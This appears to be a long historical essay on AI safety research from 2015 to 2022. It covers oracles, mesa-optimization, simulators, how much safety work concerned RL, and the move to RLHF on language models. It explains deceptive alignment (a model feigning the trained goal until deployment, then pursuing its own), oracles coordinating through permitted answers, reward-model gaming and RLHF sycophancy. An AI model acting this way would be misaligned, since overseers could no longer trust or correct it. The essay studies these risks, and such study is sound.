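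Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, a company earns a fixed profit $b$. If the prediction $o$ is public, investors and customers react to it, and the company earns

$$0.7\,b + 0.6\,o$$

For a company with $b = 6$, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, but when people read that prediction, the company earns 7.8. An oracle trained on what happens after publication would instead settle on 10.5, which would be perfectly accurate only because people believed it (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

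The counterfactual oracle's safety depends on its learning only from erasures, the cases in which its answer stays hidden. If erasures happen in 1 percent of cases, people have to ask about 100,000 questions to give it feedback on 1,000. Its answers are useful only if somebody still carries out the test after an erasure. For example, a doctor who asks whether a treatment works must try the treatment even without seeing the answer. Nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

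Safety researchers also proposed limiting an oracle to a short list of harmless answers. This fails if several oracles can cooperate. Two oracles with 32 permitted answers each can together send any of 1,024 messages, and some might be dangerous.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's work shows how strongly the theory of agents shaped thinking about predictors. They modeled the oracle as a reward-maximizing agent in an MDP, where escaping earned the highest reward. But the network in their experiment had a single hidden layer of 128 units, was trained to reduce its prediction error, and had no means of escape. The experiment confirms that such a network learns the counterfactual answer, but it provides no evidence that a trained predictor would try to escape.

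### General AI from existing methods

Other writers based their arguments on the machine learning of the time. *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, an early essay on safety, noted that learning from external feedback dominated the field but that many researchers expected this to change. It quoted Yann LeCun, a leading deep learning researcher, as writing that "the future is in unsupervised learning". Safety writers therefore had reason to think, years before GPT-2, that the most capable systems might not learn mainly from rewards or labels.

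In November 2016, Paul Christiano argued for studying what he called prosaic AGI, meaning general AI built from existing methods without any new insight into how intelligence works, though he did not claim it was certain to happen. Nobody knew how to make such a system do what people intend, and building it might teach researchers little that would help, in which case they had nothing to gain by waiting. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he expected AI that resembled current systems to be easier to align than MIRI thought, partly because he saw several separate chances to avoid a catastrophe.

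Christiano's argument fits language models well, because developers built them from familiar parts at a much larger scale. But he imagined that a variant of RL would train the network, perhaps with some imitation of people. His case for working on existing methods was therefore also a case for working on deep RL. He had already begun the experiments on human preferences with that in mind, or began them soon afterwards.

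In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, questioned how studies of superintelligence usually pictured AI, as a single agent that maximizes utility. He suggested thinking instead of many AI services, such as translation or engineering design, each of which performs a limited task. AI could still speed up AI research if developers automated one part of that work after another, and no single system would have to rewrite itself or hold a long-term goal. Gwern's essay lists Drexler's report as the opposing view, that narrow tools win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

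Drexler was right that capable AI could reach customers as a service, and that automating research did not require a single self-improving agent. He was less accurate about how developers would divide up the work. A single language model can translate, summarize and write code, so developers did not need to build a separate system for each service. His account is also less reassuring when customers can connect a general model to their own software and give it a long task.

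### Goals that training might produce

In June 2019, Evan Hubinger and four coauthors published "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems", which addressed the learned goals that the 2016 agenda had left out. They asked whether training might produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, and its goal could differ from the one used in training. They compared this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who want other things and use contraception.

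In one example, a cleaning robot learns to value the act of sweeping, and later scatters the dust so that it can sweep again. The cleaning robot in the 2016 agenda made messes because its reward was faulty, but here the error is in what the robot learned, and the reward function itself may be correct.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) treated deceptive alignment as the most worrying case. Suppose a network values A but training rewards B, and it expects 10 more training episodes followed by 1,000 in use. If it pursues A immediately, training will change its goal, so it can expect at most 10 successes. If it pursues B until training ends and then switches to A, it can expect 1,000, so deception serves its goal. This requires the network to know that training could change its goal and to expect that threat to end. It must also value A in later episodes, because otherwise it would have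 no reason to wait.

The argument is about training in general, so it covers text predictors too. But it is easier to picture for an agent, because planning well often earns an agent more reward, while a predictor is rewarded only for matching existing text. Hubinger and his coauthors reported no experiments and did not know how likely such networks were. They added to the debate about tools by arguing that a system might end up with a goal even if its designers gave it none.

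### Self-supervised learning as a route to AGI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who wrote about safety in his spare time, probably came closest to describing later systems. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), he urged people to take seriously the possibility that self-supervised learning would lead to AGI. He thought the safety problems would be quite different from those of RL, and more promising. He hoped that, with certain constraints, such a system could serve as a safe oracle with no goals of its own. He presented this as brainstorming and ended with a long list of open questions.

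A commenter on the post questioned why anyone should rely on such an oracle to design a safe AI if it answers a moral dilemma by giving the average human answer. Training rewards whatever best predicts the data, and the best prediction of what people write about a hard question may include their mistakes. Byrnes replied that a self-supervised system could also search for new ideas, but this addressed the system's ability more than its reliability.

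*Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019) raised a concern about a hypothetical system that learns to fill in missing parts of a file and is then used where people react to its output. If the system's model of the world comes to include those reactions, it might give manipulative answers instead of pure predictions.

One reader objected that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, creates no pressure to manipulate. A network predicting a story gains nothing by favoring a dull sentence that would make the following words easy to guess, because the real story continues in the same way whatever the network predicts. Byrnes, who had made much the same argument a few weeks earlier, sympathized. But a network can learn to take reactions into account without any reward for causing them. If its forecast of a company's profit accounts for people reading that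 forecast, the accurate number is 10.5, not 6. For the bank, there may be two forecasts that would each come true if made, and accuracy alone does not determine which one to give.

The objection is sound for training on a fixed collection of text, but weaker when developers train a model on people's reactions to its answers. Byrnes foresaw the setting of a modern chatbot, where a text predictor converses with people, but his hopes for a safe oracle depended on training the model only to predict. He later added a note that he was no longer excited about this direction.

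### Reactions to GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, most of the public argument was about misuse. OpenAI released a small version and withheld the largest, out of concern that people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. Some machine learning researchers complained that others could not check the results, and that the announcement encouraged alarming headlines. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled his response "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". Two graduate students reproduced the largest model that August with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

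The argument over GPT-2's release was about what people might do with the model and who should have it, which is a separate matter from alignment. A model that follows instructions perfectly can still write spam for a spammer. GPT-2 was also too weak for anyone to fear its goals, and its text often drifted off topic within a few paragraphs.

A few readers paid more attention to how GPT-2 had learned. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it could produce rudimentary summaries if a user added "TL;DR:" after an article, and it could translate a little French. In "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence", the blogger Scott Alexander argued that a model could acquire other skills by learning to predict text well. GPT-2's summaries and translations were better evidence for Byrnes's route to AGI than any abstract argument. Within months, OpenAI's safety researchers were training GPT-2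 on human preferences.

### Later assessments

Yudkowsky had listed four components that Karnofsky's tool would need and nobody knew how to build: an understanding of what the user wants, a model of the world, a way to plan, and a way to explain the result. Language models learned rough versions of the first and last from human writing. Earlier debates about oracles had paid little attention to this possibility. The oracles in those debates were usually brilliant planners that had to be given their goals by a programmer, whereas GPT-3 could follow the intent of many requests but still failed at simple plans.

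In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus argued that "agent", "oracle" and "tool" were all poor labels for GPT-3. A model that predicts text can continue a scientist's lecture or a swindler's letter, and the swindler's aims belong only to the character. janus compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters to the things those laws govern, which explains why the same model can appear honest in one conversation and dishonest in the next. The comparison also weakens Karnofsky's assurance that a tool has no motive to deceive, because a predictor without motives can still write convincingly as somebody who has them.

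"Conditioning Predictive Models" (2023), by Hubinger and four coauthors, returned to the old problems with language models in mind. They discussed self-fulfilling predictions and counterfactual oracles, and added a danger that the earlier writers had mostly missed. Suppose a user asks a model to continue a document, dated 2040, that solves a problem no person has solved. The model expects AI systems to write 20 percent of such documents and people the other 80 percent, but considers a real solution ten times as likely if an AI is the author. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is predicting an AI's words is

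$$\frac{0.2 \times 10}{0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 0.71$$

If a model predicts text written by an imagined AI with bad intentions, an accurate prediction could be harmful. Hubinger and his coauthors therefore suggested asking the model for work that capable people could plausibly have produced, which reduces the danger but also limits what the model can contribute.

These arguments assume that a model trained on human preferences is still a predictor. Safety researchers considered the hypothesis that this training only changes which author the model predicts, so that a polite assistant is one more character. They also took seriously the possibility that it produces an agent with goals of its own, and they had no reliable way to tell from a model's answers which was true.

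## How much safety research was about reinforcement learning, 2015 to 2019

RL was never the only subject of safety research, which also included Olah's work on image networks, the debates about handwritten digits and the essays on oracles. There appears to be no published count of RL's share, and any figure would depend heavily on definitions.

A paper can be about RL in at least three senses. Christiano and colleagues trained RL agents. Orseau and Armstrong used the mathematics of RL to prove theorems without training a deep network. Other writers only borrowed words such as "reward" and "policy" to discuss human values or future AI. Only papers of the first kind count as experiments by safety researchers on deep RL agents, and they are the fewest.

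It is also unclear which papers count as safety research. One definition includes only papers that nobody would have written without worrying about advanced AI. Another includes any paper that helps make AI systems more reliable, which adds thousands of papers on adversarial examples that the first definition excludes. The count also depends on whether forum posts are included.

### A database based on motive

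Riedel and Deibel selected papers by motive for their *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. They left out any paper that its authors would probably have written even without concern about transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to transform society, and they admitted that this judgment is subjective. Their 2020 release aimed for near-complete coverage of formal research since 2016 from 17 organizations, including MIRI, FHI, CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI. They divided its roughly 360 items into technical work and work on strategy, forecasting and policy, but did not record which items concerned RL.

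RL's share of safety research depends heavily on which work is counted. For 2019, the database has 73 technical papers from the safety organizations, 92 from all organizations, and 125 items when web content such as blog posts is included. Suppose that 30 of the 73 papers were about RL and none of the other items were. RL would then make up 41 percent of the first total, 33 percent of the second and 24 percent of the third.

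The yearly counts are also hard to interpret because Riedel and Deibel date published articles by when they were published. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on decision theory that had circulated since 2017, therefore counts towards 2020. They also found that technical papers from safety organizations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. They could not explain the drop, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data.

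### Grouping papers by their text

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, let an algorithm sort the literature. They took 707 papers from a preprint server and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers that opened in 2018. A language model turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, $x_i$, so that similar texts received similar numbers. The algorithm, called k-means, then divided the items into groups to minimize

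$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

where $c(i)$ is the group that contains item $i$ and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the average of that group. In other words, it looks for groups whose members lie close to their group's average. Someone has to choose the number of groups, and Kirchner and colleagues chose five. They then named the groups by looking at the most frequent authors, and checked the names against the most common words.

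| Group | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | 18% |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | 31% |
| Tool alignment | 593 | 19% |
| AI governance | 383 | 12% |
| Value alignment | 670 | 21% |

The agent group is the closest to RL, since Kirchner and colleagues describe it as work on systems that act in an environment and usually learn through RL. Without governance, the group's share rises to 20 percent. These percentages are approximate because the five groups add up to 3,201 items, while the two collections contain 2,845. The data also run to 2022, so they include several years of work on large language models.

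Forum posts probably lower the agent group's share. They make up three quarters of the two collections, and Kirchner and colleagues found that theorists tended to publish on the forum while applied researchers published papers. Stuart Armstrong wrote or co-wrote 154 items, about 16 percent of the foundations group. A short post by Armstrong counts as much as Christiano and colleagues' paper on experiments with thousands of human judgments.

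Robotics research in the data may also raise the share. The two most frequent authors in the agent group are the Berkeley roboticists Sergey Levine, with 55 items, and Pieter Abbeel, with 34. Together they account for 10 to 16 percent of the group, depending on how many items they co-wrote. Much of their research aimed to make robots learn better. But removing everything by either of them would also discard Abbeel's work on cooperative inverse RL and the off-switch game.

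The grouping also depends on which papers were in the original collection. Kirchner and colleagues started from an early version of Riedel and Deibel's database and added papers by hand, so the two sources are not independent. They later trained a classifier to distinguish safety papers from the papers they cite. Given one of each, it rated the safety paper higher about 75 percent of the time. They used it to search the preprint server's AI section and added 4,621 papers, more than six times the original number. The five groups were still recognizable in the larger collection.

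### Grouping papers by topic

Toner and Acharya, who found the large group of papers on adversarial examples, counted papers as safety research based on their topic. They searched for three kinds of research and found eight groups containing 15,197 papers in all: 6,154 on robustness, 5,004 on interpretability and 4,039, or 27 percent, on reward learning.

Not every paper in a group was relevant to safety, so Toner and Acharya read samples to estimate how many were. They give two different estimates for one reward-learning group, 81 percent and 56 percent, and slightly different ones for another. Counting only the estimated number of relevant papers in each group lowers reward learning's share to between 21 and 23 percent.

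This figure is a poor substitute for RL's share of safety research. Much of the reward-learning research was about teaching robots to imitate demonstrations, often to make them more responsive to individual users, and Toner and Acharya thought it fitted awkwardly into AI safety. They also warned that their method could miss safety work grouped with ordinary deep RL research. "Safe exploration" was one of their search terms for robustness, so some RL papers may be counted there instead. The papers also come from all years, including early work on inverse RL from 2000 and 2004.

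A count based on what safety researchers read would make RL seem far more prominent. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a long survey of the field's public work, barely covers interpretability or adversarial examples, because its author had not been following them. Robustness and interpretability together make up 73 percent of Toner and Acharya's papers, and a count based on the review's coverage would leave out most of that research.

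### A small count for 2016

None of these sources records which papers used RL, so the rough count below was made for this report. It covers 19 technical papers from December 2015 to the end of 2016 that came from MIRI, FHI or the researchers around CHAI, or that directly addressed the safety of advanced AI. A paper counts as RL if its main argument is about an agent that learns or plans to collect reward over a series of steps, or a close variant of such an agent.

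Seven papers clearly qualify. Three are "Safely Interruptible Agents", "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" and "Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning". Armstrong's "Off-policy Monte Carlo Agents with Variable Behaviour Policies" continued the work on interruption. Leike's "Exploration Potential" introduced a measure of how thoroughly an agent has explored. "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" described ideal agents that can learn about one another. "Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" analyzed when an agent would change its own goals.

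Seven of the papers were clearly not about reinforcement learning (RL). "Logical Induction", "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" were about assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. "Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents" was about programs that reason about each other. "The AGI Containment Problem" discussed how to confine an AI. "Quantilizers" and "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" concerned agents with utility functions, but neither needed RL.

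The other five are doubtful:

- "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" were agendas that only partly concerned RL.
- "The Off-Switch Game" came from the researchers who devised cooperative inverse RL, but it analyzed a single decision.
- "Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents" resembled inverse RL but relied on models of human bias.
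- "Defining Human Values for Value Learners" borrowed RL's idea of a value function for a theory of human psychology.

| Rule | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a deep RL agent | 0 | 0% |
| Clearly uses the mathematics of RL | 7 | 37% |
| Also includes the doubtful papers | 12 | 63% |
| Also includes the two on agents with utility functions | 14 | 74% |

The list is incomplete, and a few additions could change the result. Five more papers on logic would lower the share of clear cases to 29 percent, and five more on RL would raise it to 50 percent. The exact percentages are less informative than the fact that none of these papers trained a deep RL agent. Safety researchers often wrote about RL in 2016, but they produced theory and research agendas before experiments.

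That changed in 2017. Besides Christiano and colleagues' work and DeepMind's gridworlds, William Saunders and others at FHI published "Trial without Error", in which a person watched an agent play Atari games and blocked its catastrophic actions, and a classifier then learned to block them instead. Saunders and his colleagues concluded that the method would not scale. Of six papers by MIRI's researchers that year, two used the mathematics of RL, one on cooperative inverse RL and one on an agent serving two people with different beliefs. The other four were about decision theory or mathematical uncertainty.

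### Reinforcement learning in AI research at large

RL was also spreading among researchers who had no particular interest in safety. In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, Hao (2019) examined the abstract of every paper in arXiv's AI section up to November 2018 and found that mentions of RL had risen rapidly in the preceding few years. She traced the rise to AlphaGo's October 2015 victory over Fan Hui, whom she mistakenly called the world champion.

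Some of the safety community's interest therefore followed a wider trend. But the AI section covers only part of machine learning, and researchers who work on images or language often use other sections. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) searched the whole server for papers up to August 2020 with an unusual number of AI terms, then used a statistical model to identify each paper's topics. Topics typical of computer vision and language processing grew rapidly, and robotics grew too. Topics typical of the AI section, which often involved older methods based on logic, became relatively less common.

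Machine learning as a whole had therefore probably turned to RL less than the section that Hao studied suggests. The field was also growing so fast that the number of RL papers could rise without their share rising. According to Klinger and colleagues, 60 percent of the AI papers in their collection appeared after 2018. If RL had stayed at 10 percent of papers while the yearly total grew from 5,000 to 20,000, the number of RL papers would have risen from 500 to 2,000.

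The comparison suggests that safety researchers focused on RL more than machine learning researchers did, since work on vision and language was growing quickly elsewhere but received much less attention from safety teams. It does not show how large the difference was, because nobody applied the same definition of RL to both groups.

### A plausible range

A reasonable estimate is that one fifth to two fifths of technical research motivated by advanced AI was about RL, counting only papers that use RL's algorithms or mathematics. The lower figure comes from Kirchner and colleagues' groups and the higher one from the count for 2016. The share could be nearly two thirds if borderline papers and those that only borrow RL's vocabulary are included. It would be much lower if safety were defined broadly enough to include all work on adversarial examples.

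Reinforcement learning probably made up a larger share of the safety teams' neural network experiments than of safety papers, at least from 2017, because OpenAI and DeepMind ran many of those experiments. No count is available to confirm this.

Paper counts are also not enough to test the later claim that a very large fraction of the field's resources went to RL, because a forum post may take an afternoon and an experiment may take months. Staff numbers are a better guide to resources. At the end of 2016, MIRI had at least as many researchers as the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain combined. Even if everyone on the companies' teams worked on RL and nobody at MIRI did, at most about half of these researchers would have worked on RL. This estimate leaves out FHI and CHAI, and the companies' teams were new at the time.

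A proper count could start from Riedel and Deibel's database, with each paper dated by its first appearance. Two people would read every paper and record separately whether it trained an RL agent, whether that agent used a deep network, and whether the argument relied on RL's mathematics or only its vocabulary. They would also need to report how often they agreed beyond what chance would produce, usually with Cohen's kappa:

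$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often they agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. If each labeled 40 percent of the papers as RL, they would agree 52 percent of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 85 percent would give a kappa of 0.69. The doubtful papers from 2016 suggest that agreement would be hard to reach.

The same two people could then apply their rules to a random sample of machine learning papers from each year. A sample of 400 papers would give RL's share for that year to within about 5 percentage points. Estimating resources would take more work, because someone would have to find out how many months of staff time and how much computing each project used.

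## The move to language models and the charge of delay, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI's safety researchers first tried to train a language model on human preferences in mid-2017, the same summer they published their results on Atari games and simulated robots. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalled building a prototype with help from Alec Radford, a colleague who worked on language. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the later name for training on a learned model of people's preferences. The prototype used an LSTM, an older type of network, and the results did not look promising enough to scale up.

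Christiano had hoped to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018, but it took until September 2019. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, was even more convinced that language was the most important subject, and in 2018 he started a larger team to work on it. The team had to build much of the software for handling large models because colleagues were still developing GPT-2.

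### Training GPT-2 on human preferences

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. Seven months later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that they had trained a version with 774 million weights on people's judgments. The team included Christiano, Irving, Radford and Amodei. Most earlier work on reward learning had used simulated environments, but people usually express complicated values in words. OpenAI wrote in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) that its motive was to move safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans".

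The team chose four tasks. In two, GPT-2 continued a passage from a book, either in a positive tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized news articles or Reddit posts.

For each passage $x$, a labeler saw four possible texts, $y_0$ to $y_3$, and picked the best. The reward model $r$ started as a copy of GPT-2, so that it already knew something about language, and learned to predict the labeler's choice:

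$$\hat{P}(y_b \text{ chosen}) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

This formula extends the 2017 one from two options to four. If the reward model scores the four texts at 2, 1, 0 and 0, the formula gives the first a 61 percent chance of being the labeler's favorite. An RL algorithm then adjusted GPT-2 to write texts with high scores.

An Atari agent starts out knowing nothing, but GPT-2 could already write English, and RL could easily ruin that. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

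$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that the original model gives the text, $\pi$ is the probability after training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value used for news summaries, a summary that training has made 100 times as likely loses 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46 points. Without the penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment wrote strings such as "easily easily easily". The idea came from work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on generating music and dialogue, not from work on Atari games.

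On the two writing tasks, labelers preferred the model trained on 5,000 human judgments to the original GPT-2 88 percent of the time for positive tone and 86 percent for description. Training on 20,000 judgments made little difference. For positive tone, labelers also preferred the model 77 percent of the time to one whose reward came from a classifier of product reviews instead of human judgments.

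Summarizing took 60,000 judgments, which the team collected throughout training. The resulting models mostly copied whole sentences. The table gives the percentage of sentences that did not appear in the source, and the number of summaries out of 30 that the researchers judged accurate:

| Training after GPT-2's pretraining | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
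|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Supervised, on human summaries | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 | 8 |
| Human preferences | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 | 26 |
| Both | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 | 11 |

Copying helps accuracy, since a sentence lifted from an article is usually still true. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying. But they also preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones, 84 percent of the time for news and 96 percent for Reddit. The researchers disagreed, because they found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They concluded that labelers wanted to work fast and that copying was quick to check. Labelers even slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to those the model had selected.

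The reward model had therefore learned what labelers rewarded instead of what the researchers wanted. The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object had succeeded in much the same way. Ziegler and colleagues could diagnose the problem by reading the summaries, but that would not work for texts too long or technical for them to judge.

One training run failed because of a programming error that reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training in effect maximized

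$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The model still wrote fluent English, but the faulty code rewarded it for getting the worst possible ratings. The researchers had told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was. More careful labelers would have made the result worse. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which would let any labeler stop the process. Krakovna's list of specification gaming includes this case, although the model did exactly what the code rewarded and did not exploit a loophole.

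### Better summaries and InstructGPT

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, improved the method mainly by getting better judgments from the labelers. They gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. They also collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, which made it easier to catch bad data. Labelers then agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

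The team used 64,832 comparisons to train models of the same type as GPT-3, though much smaller. Labelers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion weights to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the gain came from longer summaries, but labelers still preferred those of a 6.7-billion-weight model about 65 percent of the time when length was taken into account. A contemporary summary of the work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, describes the basic setup as similar to the 2017 method.

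Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from summaries to the tasks OpenAI's customers requested. Forty contractors first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked the model's answers to train a reward model, and RL trained GPT-3 to score well on that reward model. In 85 percent of comparisons, labelers preferred the largest of the resulting InstructGPT models to GPT-3. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It did not improve on tests of social bias, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that it followed the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves.

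| Language model | Announced | Experiment with human preferences | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | September 2019 | 7 months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues, on smaller models | September 2020 | 4 months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Ouyang and colleagues, at full size | March 2022 | 22 months |

Ouyang and colleagues traced their method to the work on simulated robots and Atari games. Many of them had also come from research on deep reinforcement learning agents. Besides Christiano, Leike and Schulman, the team included Carroll Wainwright, who had built SafeLife; Alex Ray, who had built Safety Gym; and Jacob Hilton, who had studied the agent that played CoinRun.

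### The charge of misallocation

In 2022, the year InstructGPT appeared, Hendrycks and Woodside argued that the AI safety community had until recently spent "a very large fraction of its resources" on RL. As a result, few people in the community had worked on deep learning (by which they meant neural networks trained without RL), although AI researchers as a whole had put more effort into it than into RL. People had also encouraged deep learning safety researchers to use RL environments, because RL was more general. Hendrycks and Woodside thought an earlier start on deep learning might have been far better for the field.

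They blamed the community's leaders for failing to diversify, and compared research to investment. One researcher can sensibly bet on the most promising approach, but if everyone makes the same bet and it fails, the whole field fails.

A reader objected that investors diversify to reduce variance, and accept a lower expected return in exchange. Safety researchers have no reason to care about variance as such, because they want to lower the probability of catastrophe as far as possible. Their choice of field should depend on how much an extra person would add to it and how well it suits that person. A lone researcher achieves little, so each of the first few colleagues to join may add more than the one before. If safety work helps only once it is mature, concentrating on the most likely route to AGI could be correct.

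An example makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose there are ten researchers, and AGI has a 60 percent chance of coming from RL and a 40 percent chance of coming from text prediction. If the value of work on each route grows with the square root of the number of people, putting all ten on RL is worth 0.6 × √10, or 1.9. Putting seven on RL and three on text is worth 0.6 × √7 + 0.4 × √3, or 2.3, so diversifying is better even for someone indifferent to risk. But if the value grows with the square of the number of people, putting all ten on RL is worth 60, and the split is worth only 33.

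The objection is therefore a reason to reject the comparison with investment, but not the advice to diversify. The reader also supported diversifying on balance, because it would show which subjects were worth pursuing. Increasing returns are plausible within a team of three, but less so across a community in which several groups were already working on similar gridworlds.

Hendrycks and Woodside gave no figures for the "very large fraction". The phrase overstates RL's share of all technical safety research, which was probably between a fifth and two fifths, but it is more plausible for experiments on neural networks at OpenAI and DeepMind. Their claim about neglected subjects fits text better than images, since Olah and Hendrycks both worked on image classifiers during those years.

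### Later than other researchers

Safety researchers were late in the sense that they reached language models after machine learning researchers in general. Ziegler and colleagues cite work from 2015 that pretrained a network on text before adapting it to a task, and several groups succeeded with this approach in 2018. Other researchers had used RL to improve translations and summaries since 2015, with automatic scores as the reward, and by 2018 some had used human ratings to train translation systems. Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a summarizer on human ratings at about the same time as Ziegler and colleagues.

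The lag was therefore between one and four years, depending on which of these counts as the start. There was no lag in using a large pretrained model as both the agent and the reward model, which OpenAI's safety researchers were among the first to do. Seven months is also a short time to collect tens of thousands of judgments and train on them.

That gap understates the delay, however, because the team worked at OpenAI, which made GPT-2, and had started before the announcement. Safety researchers elsewhere could not get the largest version from OpenAI until November 2019.

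### Later than they would otherwise have been

Working on games could also have delayed safety researchers' move to language models. Nobody can observe what the same people would have done without games, but Christiano's history is useful evidence. He and Radford tried text in the summer of 2017 and stopped because the models were too weak, not because they preferred Atari. The later schedule slipped because the engineering took about two and a half times as long as Christiano had expected.

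Work on games also supplied much of what the team needed. The 2017 experiments provided the comparisons, the reward model and the practice of updating it as the agent improved, along with evidence that a practical amount of human feedback was enough. Christiano remembers most machine learning researchers doubting this before then. A team that had begun with text would have had to gather this evidence from networks that could barely hold a conversation.

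Starting early would probably have helped more ambitious methods even less. Christiano had expected debate, and methods that divide a hard question into easier ones, to become workable with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100.

Text models before 2018 did have some use, though. In 2017 Radford and two colleagues trained a network to predict the text of product reviews, and it could then learn to tell positive reviews from negative ones with very few labeled examples. Writing in a positive tone was also one of the tasks that GPT-2 later learned from only 5,000 judgments. A more persistent team might have managed something similar in 2017 or 2018. The only evidence that it would have failed is a prototype that Christiano described in one sentence more than five years later.

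The charge of delay is stronger against researchers outside Irving's team. Only eight people wrote the 2019 paper and nine wrote the 2020 paper, while many other safety researchers continued with RL. OpenAI released Safety Gym nine months after announcing GPT-2, and the tests of side-effect penalties on larger SafeLife boards came out after GPT-3. Some of these researchers could have studied why GPT-2's summaries were so often false, work that did not require RL.

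People were also slow to switch because researchers in every part of the field underestimated what larger text models would be able to do. Hendrycks, for example, had not specialized in RL but still needed about a year after GPT-3 to reorient himself.

The focus on RL probably delayed OpenAI's language team by a few months at most, and perhaps not at all. It probably delayed other safety researchers by a year or two, but that estimate is less certain because, even without that focus, some would have had no access to large models and others would have chosen image classifiers. RL remained in use after the move to text. Ziegler and colleagues, who wanted to make RL "practical and safe for real-world tasks", replaced the Atari player with a language model and kept the rest of the method.

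### Whether preference training helped safety

Christiano still defended the work in 2023. He believed the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people, perhaps with AI assistance, to judge a system's actions and train it to take actions they rate highly. He expected this to fail eventually, either because some consequences would be too hard to judge or because a system would behave well until it could cause harm that nobody could correct. But he thought researchers needed a working version before they could study those failures, and that more advanced proposals such as debate would use the same components.

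Critics in the safety community doubted that RLHF makes systems safer. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* collects objections, including that RLHF rewards whatever people find convincing, true or not, and that larger models trained with it agree insincerely with their users. Christiano accepted that training could produce behavior that only looks good. He replied that developers could still train models without RLHF to study the hidden problems, and that RLHF made it easier to produce realistic examples of a system misleading its judges. GPT-2's copied summaries were a mild early example, from which Stiennon and colleagues learned how to collect better judgments.

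Another criticism was that RLHF made language models easier to sell, which attracted investment and brought dangerous systems closer. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one reader blamed RLHF for most of the success of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. The reader estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion. Christiano answered that the convenient interface and improvements in the underlying models since GPT-3 mattered much more, and that training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well as RLHF.

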